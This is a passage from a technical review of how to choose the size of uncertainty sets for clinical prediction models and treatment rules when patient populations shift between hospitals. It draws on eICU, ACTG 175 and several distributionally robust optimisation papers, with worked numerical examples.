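No comparable study of hospital outcomes has followed. One obstacle is that few public clinical datasets cover many hospitals. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) describes eICU as a rare exception.

The closest attempt is *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (Zhang and Rothenhäusler, 2026), which applies a diagnostic for random shift to two health datasets. The diagnostic compares the averages of many combinations of features and outcome in two populations. Under the random-perturbation model, the standardised gaps between these averages should follow a bell curve wider than sampling error alone would produce. Sales records from ten shops fit this pattern well.

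Random shift only partly fits the health data. One dataset contains blood lead levels from NHANES, a national health survey of Americans. Some pairs of survey years, such as 2001 and 2005, showed little shift. Others, especially pairs far apart such as 1999 and 2017, departed clearly from the bell curve. Lead levels in the United States fell over that period, a directional change. The second dataset contains Medicare's payments to hospitals in 2011 for each group of diagnoses. Random shift explained part of the difference between California and seven Midwestern states, but not the most extreme gaps.

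Zhang and Rothenhäusler also used summary statistics from the target population to update a model. In the Medicare data, the update reduced squared prediction error by about 26% to 39% in Michigan, Minnesota and Wisconsin, and made almost no difference in Missouri and Indiana. But their method is designed to use average outcomes as well as average features from the target population, so its success doesn't show that features alone can reveal a conditional shift. Payments are also a poor stand-in for patient outcomes because they depend partly on administrative rules.

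eICU data would allow a more direct test. One could calculate both standardised shifts for in-hospital death for each pair of hospitals, then count how often the conditional shift exceeds the covariate shift.

### Differences that have a direction

A new treatment protocol changes outcomes for a whole class of patients in the same direction. Suppose a hospital adopts one that reduces deaths from sepsis by a third, while its patients have the same average age, sex mix and blood pressure as before. Every gap in the formula for δ̂² is then close to zero, so the estimated shift is too. Collecting more demographic variables would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

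The two hospitals where Subbaswamy and colleagues tested their sepsis model show how demographics can fail to reveal a difference in care. The share of women differed by only 0.06 standard deviations, while the share of patients who had a lactate test differed by 0.38, about six times as much. The rate of sepsis differed by 0.05, about what we would expect if demographics, care and outcomes typically differed by similar amounts. The lactate result doesn't refute that assumption, because an estimate from sex alone is so imprecise that a sixfold discrepancy would occur about one time in ten even if the assumption were correct.

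Demographics can also suggest too large a change in care and outcomes. If eICU hospital 199 supplies the training data, the share of Black patients is 2.3 standard deviations higher at hospital 243. If this were a random shift, mortality among patients with the same features would typically differ by a similar number of standard deviations. For a death rate near 10%, that is about 69 percentage points, which is implausibly large. The difference in race reflects who lives near each hospital, so there is no reason to expect an equally large difference in care.

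Jin and Rothenhäusler allow for this by combining two kinds of shift. In their model, a systematic change first alters the distribution of some features, as when a hospital specialises in older patients, and then a random perturbation affects everything. They correct the systematic part by reweighting and estimate δ from the remaining features. To find features that belong in the systematic part, they check whether any remaining feature has shifted more than a random perturbation would explain. With ten features remaining, the threshold is about 2.8 times the expected variation.

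The check would probably detect the racial difference between 199 and 243, and perhaps the difference in lactate testing. It can't detect the new sepsis protocol, because the protocol changes no feature. The model doesn't allow for such a protocol either, since it permits systematic changes only in the features and treats any change in outcomes among patients with the same features as random. A developer who uses δ̂ to choose a set size is therefore assuming that the new hospital has no such protocol, which someone there could quickly confirm or deny.

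### Demographic distance and model performance

There is little evidence that demographic distance warns of poor performance, whatever the cause. Tan and colleagues found no significant link between changes in racial mix and changes in accuracy.

Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, reports another weak result. The study used records from MIMIC-IV and eICU to compare a random forest and a logistic regression that predict death in hospital. Across 156 patient subgroups, the rank correlation between a measure of distributional distance and the difference in AUROC between the models was −0.138, so if anything, the models differed slightly less in the more distant subgroups.

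That AUC difference is between two models tested on the same patients. It doesn't measure how one model's performance changes between hospitals, or how outcomes vary among patients with the same features, so the correlation is not evidence against the random-perturbation model. The correlation does suggest that distance poorly predicts where the choice of model matters, though this is uncertain. Adu Bonsu describes the analysis as exploratory, and the ranking of subgroups by an index that includes the AUC difference had a correlation of only 0.032 with their ranking by the AUC difference in a separate part of the data. A measure this unstable tends to correlate weakly with anything else.

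### A separate size for hidden selection

If the visible shift can't be trusted to reveal the conditional shift, a developer can give the conditional shift its own limit. Lei, Sahoo and Wager (2023), in *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection*, do this for treatment rules learned from a trial. They imagine that the trial's participants come from the target population, and let S = 1 mean that a patient took part. Participation may depend on recorded features in any way, but its dependence on anything else has a limit Γ:

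$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\;\le\;\frac{\Pr(S=1\mid X,Y(0),Y(1))}{\Pr(S=1\mid X)}\;\le\;\Gamma$$

Y(0) and Y(1) are the patient's outcomes without and with treatment. If Γ = 1, patients with the same features were equally likely to take part, whatever their outcomes would have been. If Γ = 2, a patient's chance of taking part can be anywhere from half to twice the average for patients with the same features. If that average is 10%, two patients with identical records could have chances of 5% and 20%, a fourfold difference. A clinician who reads Γ = 2 as "one patient is at most twice as likely to take part as another" would therefore accept more hidden selection than intended.

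Patients who were half as likely as average to take part are twice as common in the target population as in the trial, among patients with the same features. *Learning from a Biased Sample* (2022) applies the same limit to prediction models. For each set of features x, its method leads to the worst-case loss

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_P[\ell\mid X=x]+\left(1-\frac{1}{\Gamma}\right)\mathrm{CVaR}_{1/(\Gamma+1)}(\ell\mid X=x)$$

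where CVaR, the conditional value at risk, is the average loss over the worst fraction 1/(Γ + 1) of patients with those features. For Γ = 2, the worst case is half the ordinary average plus half the average over the worst third. Model A misclassifies 30% of older patients, so the error rate in the worst third of them is 90%, and the worst case for older patients is 15% + 45% = 60%. The table shows what this does at the hospital with 60% older patients, where the age mix is known.

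| Γ | Error rate, younger | Error rate, older | Error rate at the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 22% |
| 1.5 | 15% | 45% | 33% |
| 2 | 20% | 60% | 44% |
| 3 | 30% | 77% | 58% |

For small values of Γ, the limit multiplies every error rate by Γ. At Γ = 2, models B and C have worst cases of 36.8% and 38%, so B remains the best of the three, as it was without hidden selection. In this range, a larger Γ makes the stress test look more alarming but doesn't change which model a developer would pick by error rate.

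Γ can change which treatment a rule chooses. Suppose nearly all patients with a certain record score 5 on an outcome scale without a drug. With the drug, two thirds of them score 8 and one third score 0. The average is then 5.33, so an ordinary rule gives them the drug. If the non-responders were 1.125 times as common at the new hospital, they would make up 37.5% of these patients and the average would fall to 5. The rule that maximises the worst-case outcome therefore withholds the drug once Γ exceeds 1.125. This happens even when the rule may be any function of the features, the case in which a change in patient mix does no harm. Because such rules can be very cautious, Lei and colleagues also derive one that maximises the worst-case gain over current practice, so the hospital changes its practice only when the data clearly support the change.

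Even complete feature records from the target hospital cannot determine Γ, because they show how common each kind of patient is, while Γ concerns how patients of the same kind fare. Two hospitals could send the developer identical files even if model A's error rates were 10% and 30% at one and 20% and 60% at the other. To distinguish them, the developer would need a sample with outcomes, and the next choice of method depends on such a sample.

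The recorded features can give a rough idea of how large Γ should be. If age had not been recorded, the hospital where 60% of patients are older would need a Γ of 3, because older patients are three times as common there as in training. A clinician could then ask whether any unrecorded characteristic is likely to matter as much as age. The answer remains a judgement, because an unrecorded difference could be larger than any recorded one.

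### When hospitals record outcomes only for some patients

Differences in testing create a further problem, because outcomes are known only for tested patients. Suppose the training data contain 800 younger and 200 older patients, and doctors order the test that reveals the outcome for half of the younger patients and a quarter of the older ones. Model A's average loss is 0.122 over the 450 tested patients and 0.14 over all 1,000. If the developer reweights the tested patients by age, using density ratios of 0.5 for younger patients and 3 for older ones, the estimated loss for the hospital with 60% older patients is 0.186. The correct figure is 0.22, which the developer can get by also dividing each patient's weight by the probability of being tested.

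In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) develop an estimator that makes both corrections and test it on eICU. They train models at hospital 208, whose patients are close to the database's average, and estimate the models' performance at three hospitals with different demographics. Patients at hospital 443 are younger and more often African American, those at 199 are more often White, and those at 283 are older and more often listed as "other" or unknown ethnicity.

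One set of experiments used real features and simulated outcomes, so the true loss was known. Older patients had a higher risk and were less likely to have a recorded outcome. The paper's estimator had the smallest bias at all three hospitals. But at hospital 199, a method that ignored the difference in patients had a similar overall error, perhaps because its patients differ from those at hospital 208 mainly in race, while the simulated risk depended on age.

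They then used four real outcomes that depend on laboratory tests: raised levels of B-type natriuretic peptide (a sign of heart failure), troponin-I and creatine kinase (signs of heart or muscle damage), and low blood oxygen. The estimated loss varied substantially between hospitals for natriuretic peptide and blood oxygen, but was more stable for troponin-I and creatine kinase. The hospitals and their demographic differences were the same in all four cases, so the distance between two patient populations cannot by itself determine how much a model's performance will change.

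These estimates can't be checked against true values, because nobody knows the results of tests that doctors didn't order. They also assume that patients with the same features have the same outcomes at both hospitals, and that testing is unrelated to the outcome among patients with the same features. Ulichney and Coston point out that neither assumption can be tested directly with the data. The second looks doubtful here, because the features are demographics, admission characteristics and the type of intensive care unit, and a doctor usually orders a troponin test for a more specific reason, such as chest pain.

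When they simulated a conditional shift, every method they compared, including their own, became more biased as the shift grew. Hospital 199 has troponin results for some of its patients, and comparing those with the model's predictions would partly test the assumption. But the comparison would cover only patients whose doctors had reason to suspect heart damage.

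## Setting the size with a sample of the target hospital's patients

If a hospital can supply even fifty patient records, the developer can also try many set sizes and see which works best on those patients. Mo and colleagues do this for treatment rules. Using only the training data, they fit one robust rule for each of many values of the robustness constant c, which limits how unevenly the set may reweight the training patients. They then use a calibration sample from the target hospital to estimate each rule's value there, and keep the rule with the highest estimate. In their main simulation, c ran from 1.19 to 20 in steps of 0.19, which gave a hundred rules.

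The calibration sample is not used to fit the rules, so the result can only be as good as the best candidate. Widening the range of candidates also has a drawback, because the training data may be too few to fit the most cautious ones well. When k = 2, one term of the error bound that Mo and colleagues derive for a fitted rule grows roughly as the seventh power of c once c is large.

### Samples with outcomes and samples with features only

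The same procedure works for prediction models, such as models A, B and C from the running example, where 20% of training patients are older. If only the age mix may change and k = 2, A has the lowest worst-case loss for c up to 1.09, B for c between 1.09 and 1.70, and C for larger c, so choosing c means choosing one of the three models. At the hospital where 60% of patients are older, B is the best choice because it has the lowest error rate, 18.4%, compared with 22% for A and 19% for C.

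If the hospital sends fifty records with outcomes, the developer can count each model's errors, but fifty patients are too few to compare the models reliably. A would make fewer errors than B in between a fifth and a third of such samples, depending on how often both are wrong about the same patients. The sample would hardly distinguish B from C.

With features only, the developer counts the older patients and applies the error rates from training. The developer then chooses B whenever the sample contains between 19 and 37 older patients, which happens about 98% of the time. The count is much more reliable because it isn't affected by chance in each patient's outcome. However, the calculation assumes that each model's error rate among older patients is the same as in training. If B were wrong about 40% of older patients at this hospital instead of 20%, the developer would still choose it.

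Mo and colleagues face the same trade-off with treatment rules. For m calibration patients, their two estimates are

$$\hat V_{\text{randomised}}(d)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \frac{\mathbb 1[d(X_i)=A_i]\,Y_i}{\pi(A_i\mid X_i)}\qquad\qquad \hat V_{\text{features}}(d)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \hat C(X_i)\,d(X_i)$$

The first estimate is the weighted average described earlier for randomised trials, where π is the probability of the treatment that the patient received. It requires each patient's treatment A and outcome Y. The second requires only features and uses Ĉ, the benefit of treatment +1 over treatment −1 estimated from the training data, to average the advantage of the rule's choices over the opposite ones. The two estimates are on different scales, but they would rank the rules identically if there were no estimation error and treatment effects carried over from the training data to the target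 hospital.

A randomised sample requires a small trial at the target hospital, in which the developer knows π or can estimate it from the data. The hospital's ordinary treatment records would be easier to obtain, but they could replace a trial only if they included every factor that influenced both the doctors' treatment choices and the outcome. That is a strong assumption when sicker patients tend to get the more aggressive treatment.

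### How much fifty patients help

In the illustration described earlier, the robust rule with c = 20 fell 9.16% short of the best linear rule at one target hospital, while the ordinary rule fell 94.49% short. But across all the shifted populations, the robust rule ranged from 37.4 percentage points worse than the ordinary rule to 85.3 points better. Mo and colleagues removed nearly all of that worst-case loss by choosing c separately for each population, using fifty randomised patients. The range was then from 1.70 points worse to 82.4 points better.

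The results are less favorable in a second simulation, with 1,000 training patients and ten features, when the hospital resembles the training population. The table gives each rule's value as a percentage of the best linear rule's value at the same hospital. Only the means of the first two features change, each by the number of standard deviations shown. The regression rule predicts outcomes from features and treatment and makes no allowance for a shift.

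| Shift in each mean | Ordinary rule | Regression rule | Robust, c from 50 randomised patients | Robust, c from 50 patients' features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 83% | 84% | 93% |
| 0.734 | 72% | 78% | 77% | 78% |
| 1.469 | 45% | 78% | 85% | 86% |
| 1.958 | 17% | 68% | 90% | 91% |

No robustness is needed in the first row, but chance differences among the fifty outcomes often favour a large c, and the tuned rule does 11 points worse than the ordinary one. Tuning with features alone loses only about 2 points. At a moderate shift, the regression rule does as well as either robust rule, so a developer should include something like it in the comparison. The robust rules are clearly better only at the larger shifts. Across all the shifts tested, the rule tuned with randomised patients was at most 24% below the best linear rule, while the ordinary rule was up to 108% below it, which is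 worse than choosing treatments by coin toss.

Treatment effects carried over exactly to the target hospital in those simulations, which favours the features-only sample. They did not carry over in the simulation with two hidden subgroups described earlier, where one subgroup's share fell from 75% in training to 10% at the target hospital. For a patient whose features are equally typical of both subgroups, the average benefit of treatment +1 is −0.75 in training and +1.2 at the target hospital. A features-only estimate still uses −0.75, so it scores rules higher for choosing the wrong treatment.

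Tuning with features therefore barely helped there. The resulting rule reached 70% of the best linear rule's value, compared with 69% for the ordinary rule and 76% for the rule tuned with randomised patients. When the subgroup's share fell only to 50%, all the rules reached 96–97%, so a small violation of the assumption did little damage.

### Women in an HIV trial

The only test on real patients used data from ACTG 175, the HIV trial mentioned earlier. Mo and colleagues compared zidovudine plus zalcitabine with didanosine alone, using the change in a patient's CD4 count after about 20 weeks as the outcome. Women represented the target hospital's patients. Of the 180 women who received either treatment, 50 formed the calibration sample, and the others went into the training data and the test set described earlier. They repeated this random split 1,500 times.

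| Rule | Average rise in women's CD4 count |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.6 |
| Robust, c from 50 women's features | 11.2 |
| Robust, c from 50 randomised women | 11.8 |
| Robust, best c in hindsight | 13.9 |

The last row uses the test outcomes to choose c, so no developer could rely on matching it. It suggests that a gain of 3.3 cells was possible. Tuning with randomised patients obtained about a third of that gain, and tuning with features obtained about a sixth. The standard errors are between 0.8 and 0.9. They come from repeated splits of the same 180 women, so they understate the uncertainty about other women.

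Mo and colleagues give two possible reasons for the weak result. The random forests that estimated treatment benefits may not have worked well for women, and the outcome has a heavy-tailed distribution, which makes estimates from fifty patients erratic. For example, one woman's CD4 count rose by 158. Each woman had about an even chance of either treatment, so if this woman is in the calibration sample, she adds 2 × 158/50, or 6.3, to the estimated value of every rule that would have given her the treatment she received. This is almost twice the difference between the ordinary rule and the best robust one.

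The benefit of a large c may also depend on very few patients. As c increased, the rules stopped favouring didanosine for patients with recorded homosexual activity. Mo and colleagues cite this as part of the reason why rules with a larger c suited the women better. Only six of the women had such activity recorded. CD4 counts rose by an average of 76 in the four who took the combination and fell by an average of 112 in the two who took didanosine. Six women are too few to establish which treatment other women should get.

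### Why the best c need not match the distance to the hospital

The best constant for the women was 16.2, far above the 2.46 needed to include a clinic that treats only women. The tuned constant can also be too small to include the target hospital. In the last row of the simulation table, the set includes the target hospital only when c is at least about 46. The largest candidate was 20, so none of the sets included the hospital, but the tuned rules still achieved 90% of the best linear rule's value.

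Tuning c finds the rule that performs best on the sample, but many values of c can lead to the same rule. Model B is the robust choice for any c between 1.09 and 1.70, and the hospital with 60% older patients is at a distance of 1.41. If B performs best on the calibration sample, c = 1.1 and c = 1.6 therefore fit equally well, even though only the set for c = 1.6 includes the hospital.

A developer should not present a tuned c as an estimate of how much the hospital's patients differ. An auditor should not reject a tuned c of 1.2 just because the hospital's demographic table shows that c must be at least 2.52 for the set to include the hospital, since the rule may still be the best available. But the worst-case value calculated for c = 1.2 is not guaranteed to hold for that hospital, and the only support for the rule is its performance in the calibration sample.

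### Whether to centre the set on the training patients

Li, Li and Luedtke (2020), in *Discussion of Kallus (2020) and Mo, Qi, and Liu (2020)*, ask why a developer who has the target hospital's records would still build the uncertainty set around the training patients. Their example has a single feature with three values, which could stand for younger, middle-aged and older patients. Each group makes up a third of the training population. At one hospital the shares are 25%, 50% and 25%, and a set with c = 1.06 is large enough to include it. At another they are 5%, 90% and 5%, which requires

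$$c=\sqrt{3\,(0.05^2+0.90^2+0.05^2)}\approx 1.56$$

Because the three groups are equally common in training, this larger set also includes a hospital where 90% of patients are younger and one where 90% are older. The rule must guard against both, even though the developer would already know from a sample of fifty patients, about 45 of them middle-aged, that the actual hospital was neither.

This caution can rule out the best decision. Suppose the hospital must offer a drug to everyone or to nobody, and the drug changes an outcome score by +1.8 in middle-aged patients and by −1 in the others. Its average effect in the training population is −0.07, and the worst case over any larger uncertainty set is lower still. The robust rule therefore treats nobody, whatever the value of c, so choosing c with a calibration sample cannot change the decision. Yet at the hospital where 90% of patients are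 middle-aged, treating everyone would raise the average score by 0.9 × 1.8 − 0.1 = 1.52.

Li, Li and Luedtke suggest centring the set on the target hospital instead. To do this, the developer averages over the calibration patients' features when fitting the rule, and estimates the treatment benefits from the training data alone or from both datasets. The hospital then belongs to the set however small c is. With c = 1.06, the share of middle-aged patients cannot fall below about 79%, and treating everyone gains at least 1.2 points, so the robust rule now gives everyone the drug.

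They leave open how to choose c for such a set, but mention one possibility, which is to make the set a confidence region for the hospital's true patient mix. With three groups, the usual chi-square approximation gives a 95% region at about c = 1.06 for 50 patients and about 1.01 for 200. A size chosen this way covers sampling error, so it shrinks as the hospital sends more records, but it doesn't allow for later changes in the hospital's patients.

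The proposal is weaker for real records, which contain many more than three kinds of patient. With ten features, fifty patients cover only a few of the possible combinations, and reweighting those fifty cannot add the missing ones. A rule fitted to the features of so few patients may also overfit, whereas the original procedure fits its rules to all the training patients and uses the fifty only to select one of those rules.

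Li, Li and Luedtke find the original centring natural when one rule must serve several hospitals and each has supplied a calibration sample. The developer can then choose the c whose rule has the highest value at the hospital where it does worst. Of the three prediction models, the developer would choose B for two hospitals with 20% and 60% older patients, and C if a third hospital had only older patients. Li, Li and Luedtke expect a rule chosen this way to do well at a variety of later hospitals too, though this depends on how much those hospitals resemble the ones that supplied samples.

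*Learning Sequential Decisions from Multiple Sources via Group-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) has a similar aim for treatments that doctors revise over time. It uses records from several health systems to learn a single treatment policy, chosen to improve results at the system where the policy does worst. Its uncertainty set also includes combinations of components from different systems, so it covers some environments that match none of them. An evaluation on held-out multiple sclerosis records suggested better results than the baseline methods at the worst-served system. Those results are estimates from past treatment decisions, since no patients were treated under the new policy.

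### Getting more from a small sample

Li, Li and Luedtke also object that the estimates used to tune c waste information. The randomised estimate leaves out the training data and every calibration patient whose treatment differs from the one the rule would assign. One of their alternatives predicts outcomes from features and treatment, then averages the predictions for the treatments the rule would assign. It corrects these predictions using the errors observed in both samples, with training patients weighted by an estimated density ratio.

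They compared the estimates for one fixed rule, using the simulation design of Mo and colleagues with the first two means shifted by 0.734 and 1.469. With fifty calibration patients, the mean squared error was 0.337 for the simple randomised estimate and 0.095 for the alternative. The simple estimate needed about 200 patients to be as accurate as the alternative was with fifty.

The original features-only estimate did much worse. Its mean squared error was 1.24 with 50 patients and 1.14 with 1,000. Most of that error came from bias in the treatment benefits learned from the training data, and more records from the target hospital cannot remove that bias. A corrected version, which also needs no outcomes from the hospital, reduced the error to 0.37 with 50 patients and 0.08 with 1,000.

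Tuning with the biased estimate still worked well in the earlier simulations. Choosing c only requires ranking the rules correctly, and a bias that affects all of them about equally does not change the ranking. The bias would matter more if the developer also wanted to tell the hospital what benefit to expect. Li, Li and Luedtke tested how accurately their estimators measure one rule's value, not whether tuning c with them produces better rules.

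In their reply, *Rejoinder* (2021), Mo and colleagues agree that the more efficient estimates are competitive when the target sample grows in proportion to the training sample, but argue that these estimates may do poorly when the target sample is much smaller. They say tuning c requires fewer target records, avoids estimating a density ratio, helps when privacy rules restrict data sharing, and offers some protection against unanticipated shifts.

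The reply does not directly address the proposal to centre the set on the target hospital, and only some of its arguments apply to it. Avoiding a density ratio does not favour the original procedure, because a target-centred set doesn't need one either. Privacy is a better argument, because the developer needs the hospital's feature records to fit a rule using a set centred on them. Under the original procedure, the developer can send the hundred fitted rules to the hospital, which tests them on its own patients and returns a score for each.

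### Combining the two populations

*Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kepplinger and Vidyashankar, 2026) avoids choosing a single centre for the uncertainty set. It guards only against populations that are close to both the training population and a hybrid population. The hybrid has the target hospital's mix of features but keeps the training outcomes for patients with the same features. The method needs feature records from the target hospital but no outcomes.

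The age mix at the hospital with 60% older patients contributes 0.38 to its KL divergence from the training population. If outcomes among patients of the same age also differ by a divergence of 0.05, the limit around the training population must be at least 0.43 for the set to include the hospital. The limit around the hybrid can be as low as 0.05, because the hybrid already has the hospital's age mix. But choosing that limit requires an assumption about conditional shift, which a sample without outcomes cannot support. Kepplinger and Vidyashankar acknowledge that the target sample alone cannot verify the modelling assumption that the hospital belongs to the set.

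When both limits use KL divergence, the set acts like a single set centred on a population between the training population and the hybrid. This population weights each training patient in proportion to w^α, where w is the density ratio and α lies between 0 (the training population) and 1 (the hybrid). In the running example, α = 0.5 gives a population with 38% older patients, compared with 20% in training and 60% at the hospital. Reducing large weights helps because the developer has to estimate w, and a few overestimated ratios could otherwise dominate the fit. The smaller the limit around the hybrid, the closer α must be to 1, so a developer who expects little conditional shift ends up near the target-centred set that Li, Li and Luedtke proposed.

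Kepplinger and Vidyashankar explain why a compromise can be best with a simpler problem, in which both populations supply outcomes and the aim is to estimate the target's average outcome. Let v_S and v_T be the sampling variances of the averages in the training and target samples, and suppose that the true averages differ by at most Δ. The best weight for the target sample's average, in the worst case, is

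$$\alpha^*=\frac{v_S+\Delta^2}{v_S+v_T+\Delta^2}$$

If blood pressure has a standard deviation of 10 mmHg, 1,000 training patients and 50 target patients give v_S = 0.1 and v_T = 2. If the populations have the same average, the target sample should get 5% of the weight. If the averages may differ by 1 mmHg, it should get 35%, and if they may differ by 3 mmHg, 82%. A larger target sample should also get more weight, but the developer still has to supply Δ. Kepplinger and Vidyashankar tested their full method on simulated data and images of clothing, so it has yet to be shown useful for hospitals.

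Treatment and outcome data from the target population can be used to decide how much to borrow from elsewhere. *Integrative learning of individualized treatment rules from multiple studies* (2026) describes a method that learns a treatment rule for one study with help from another that compared partly different treatments. A constant κ controls how much the second study influences the rule. It is chosen by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back some patients to test the rule. This selects a positive κ if the second study helps and a value near zero if it is misleading. One version of the method needs only the second study's finished rule, while the other uses its patient records. Like a tuned c, κ is chosen for performance, so it can be near zero because the second study is noisy, even if its patients are similar.

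*Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Individualized Treatment Rules Integrating Multi-Source Data* (Cui, Su and Zhao, 2026) allows outcomes among patients with the same features to differ between the sources and the target. For each patient, the uncertainty set contains mixtures of the sources' outcome distributions for patients with those features. The weights start from the probability that such a patient belongs to each source, and the uncertainty level determines how far they may move. If a drug helps patients with a certain record by 3 points at one hospital and harms them by 1 point at another, and the starting weights are 80% and 20%, the expected benefit is 2.2 points. A cautious rule recommends the drug unless the uncertainty level allows the first hospital's weight to fall below 25%.

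Applying these weights to a patient at the target hospital requires that patient's features. Cui and colleagues tune the uncertainty level with an adaptive procedure and report better performance than existing methods in simulations and two applications to real data. Their uncertainty set can include a conditional shift only if some mixture of the sources would produce it. In the example, a target hospital where the drug harmed these patients by 2 points would lie outside the set at any uncertainty level.

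### Using observed errors to set the radius

A developer who has outcomes from the target hospital can also measure how a model's predictions go wrong and correct them before choosing a size. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu, 2026) does this for models that predict a whole distribution for a numerical outcome, such as length of stay. For each held-out record, the method calculates the probability the model gave to an outcome no larger than the observed one. If the model is right, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If most are above 0.5, patients tend to stay longer than predicted. The method estimates how these probabilities are distributed for patients with given features and uses the result to adjust every distribution in the uncertainty set.

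The radius then has to cover only the error that remains. For outcomes spanning a range Δ, a radius that includes the true outcome distribution with probability at least 1 − a is

$$\varepsilon=\Delta\left[r_n+\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/a)}{2m}}\right]$$

Here r_n bounds the error in the correction estimated from n held-out patients, and m is the number of simulated outcomes. For stays of 0 to 30 days, 90% coverage and 10,000 simulated outcomes, the radius is about 6 days with 50 patients and about 1.7 days with 1,000. These figures come from a standard bound for the simplest case, in which the same correction works for every patient. A correction that varies with patients' features would need more data.

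The formula supports the size with data in a way that a distance from the training population cannot, but it requires the held-out records to represent future patients. Records from the training hospital would calibrate the radius for that hospital rather than for the target hospital. Zhou and colleagues also approximate r_n in practice with a bootstrap, which refits the correction on resampled records.

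In four simulations, their method generally made better decisions as the number of calibration records increased. Its advantage over refitting the original model was greatest when that model could not represent the true distribution, such as when it could not predict rare, very large outcomes. When the outcomes had only shifted by a constant amount, refitting eventually did about as well. They also applied the method to real power outages in Indianapolis, updating the radius from the previous 12 months of results, and kept losses lower and steadier than with a fixed or regularly refitted model. A hospital could update its radius the same way if outcomes arrive soon enough to reflect its current patients.

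## Setting the size when the future hospital is unknown

A developer who will sell a model to any hospital that wants it has no demographic table or calibration sample to work from. The developer can measure how much hospitals have differed in the past and assume that the next one will differ about as much. Alternatively, the developer can work out how large a shift would make the model unacceptable and let each hospital judge whether its patients could differ that much.

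### Ranking the hospitals already seen

Suppose older patients make up 20% of the training population, and the developer has records from 12 other hospitals, where the shares are 12, 14, 15, 17, 19, 21, 22, 24, 27, 30, 36 and 45%. For each hospital, the developer calculates the smallest set that would have included it. If only the age mix can change, the hospital with 45% older patients needs a minimum share of α = 0.2/0.45 = 0.44, and the one with 36% needs 0.56. A set with α = 0.44 would have included all 12 hospitals.

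Its chance of including a thirteenth depends on whether the 13 hospitals are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. If they are, each has the same chance of being the one that needs the largest set, so the new hospital exceeds the other 12 with a probability of at most 1/13, or 7.7%. To state this generally, write the sizes so that a larger number means a larger set, as with 1/α or the robustness constant c, and let s₍ᵣ₎ be the r-th smallest of K past sizes. Then

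$$\Pr\left(s_{\text{new}}>s_{(r)}\right)\;\le\;\frac{K+1-r}{K+1}$$

The bound for the largest of the K sizes is 1/(K + 1). Lowering it to 5% takes 19 hospitals, and 1% takes 99. More patients from the same 12 hospitals would not lower the bound.

The argument needs no assumption about how the sizes are distributed. Past hospitals usually have outcome records, so the developer can also measure how much outcomes for similar patients differed between them. But a single past hospital can determine which model comes out best. With the largest size, the set includes hospitals where up to 45% of patients are older, and model B is the best of the three models in the running example. A developer who accepts a 2/13 (15.4%) probability that the new hospital falls outside the set can use the second-largest size, which lowers that limit to 36%, and then model A is the best.

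The 7.7% is also an average over all possible groups of 12 hospitals. If hospitals are independent draws from one large population, there is a 7% chance that more than a fifth of future hospitals exceed the largest value among the 12. The developer needs 59 hospitals to be 95% sure that no more than 5% of future hospitals exceed the largest value. The bound also covers only one new hospital. If 100 hospitals install the model, about eight could lie outside the set, and the probability that at least one does can be as high as 100/112, or 89%.

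The 12 hospitals must not have contributed to the training data, or they will look closer to it than a new hospital would. Developers with few hospitals may instead leave out each one in turn and train on the rest, but the training population then changes each time, so the simple bound no longer applies exactly. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) adapts both ways of dividing the data to give each prediction a valid margin of error in a new environment. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) bases similar guarantees on hierarchical exchangeability, which here means that swapping hospitals, or patients within a hospital, would not change the joint distribution of the data. *Distributionally Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (2020) similarly estimates a shift size from the divergence between cities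 already seen.

### When the next hospital is unlike the earlier ones

Hospitals that volunteer research data probably resemble each other more than hospitals in general do. Suppose 10% of all hospitals differ from the training population by more than a given amount, but only 3% of volunteers do. The chance that twelve hospitals all stay within that amount is 28% if they are chosen at random and 69% if they are volunteers. With volunteers, the developer would therefore choose too small a set much more often than the formula suggests.

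The type of care can differ as well. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2016), in *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records*, describe the Wells score, which estimates the probability of a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg. Researchers developed the score with hospital outpatients, and 3% of those in its low-risk group had a clot. When Oudega and colleagues tested it in primary care, 12% of the low-risk group had one. Sampling more outpatient clinics would not have made a general practice exchangeable with them.

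Hospitals in the same network share protocols and suppliers, so 12 hospitals from three networks may provide little more information than three hospitals would. Their records may also be ten years old when the thirteenth hospital installs the model. The developer can partly address this by comparing early training data with later records from the other hospitals, so that the sizes include several years of change. The developer must then assume that medicine will change about as much in the coming years as it did in that period.

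### Estimating the shift from differences between patients

A developer whose data all come from one source has no past hospitals to rank. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, estimate a size from differences between patients instead. Their method is for models that give a set of plausible outcomes, such as a range for a patient's length of stay. *Conformal prediction* makes these ranges just wide enough to contain the true outcome for a chosen percentage of held-out patients, say 95%. This percentage, the *coverage*, then also holds on average for new patients from the same population, but it can fall when the population changes. If the ranges cover a fraction β of the training population, their coverage in any population within a chi-square divergence of ρ is at least

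$$\beta-\sqrt{\rho\,\beta(1-\beta)}$$

when this is positive. This uses the definition of the divergence without a factor of ½. (The paper prints 2ρ in place of ρ, which fits the definition with that factor.) The hospital with 60% older patients has a divergence of 1, so coverage of 95% could fall to 73% there. To guarantee 95%, the developer would have to widen the ranges until they covered 99.8% of the training population.

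To choose ρ, Cauchois and colleagues look for groups of held-out patients whose outcomes the ranges cover poorly. The developer sets a minimum group size, such as a third of the patients. The algorithm draws thousands of random combinations of the features. For each combination, it finds the band of values with the lowest coverage among those that contain at least the minimum number of patients. It then widens the ranges until coverage in the worst band reaches 95% for most of the combinations, and converts the extra width into a value of ρ. A faster version uses regression to find one combination of features that predicts large errors.

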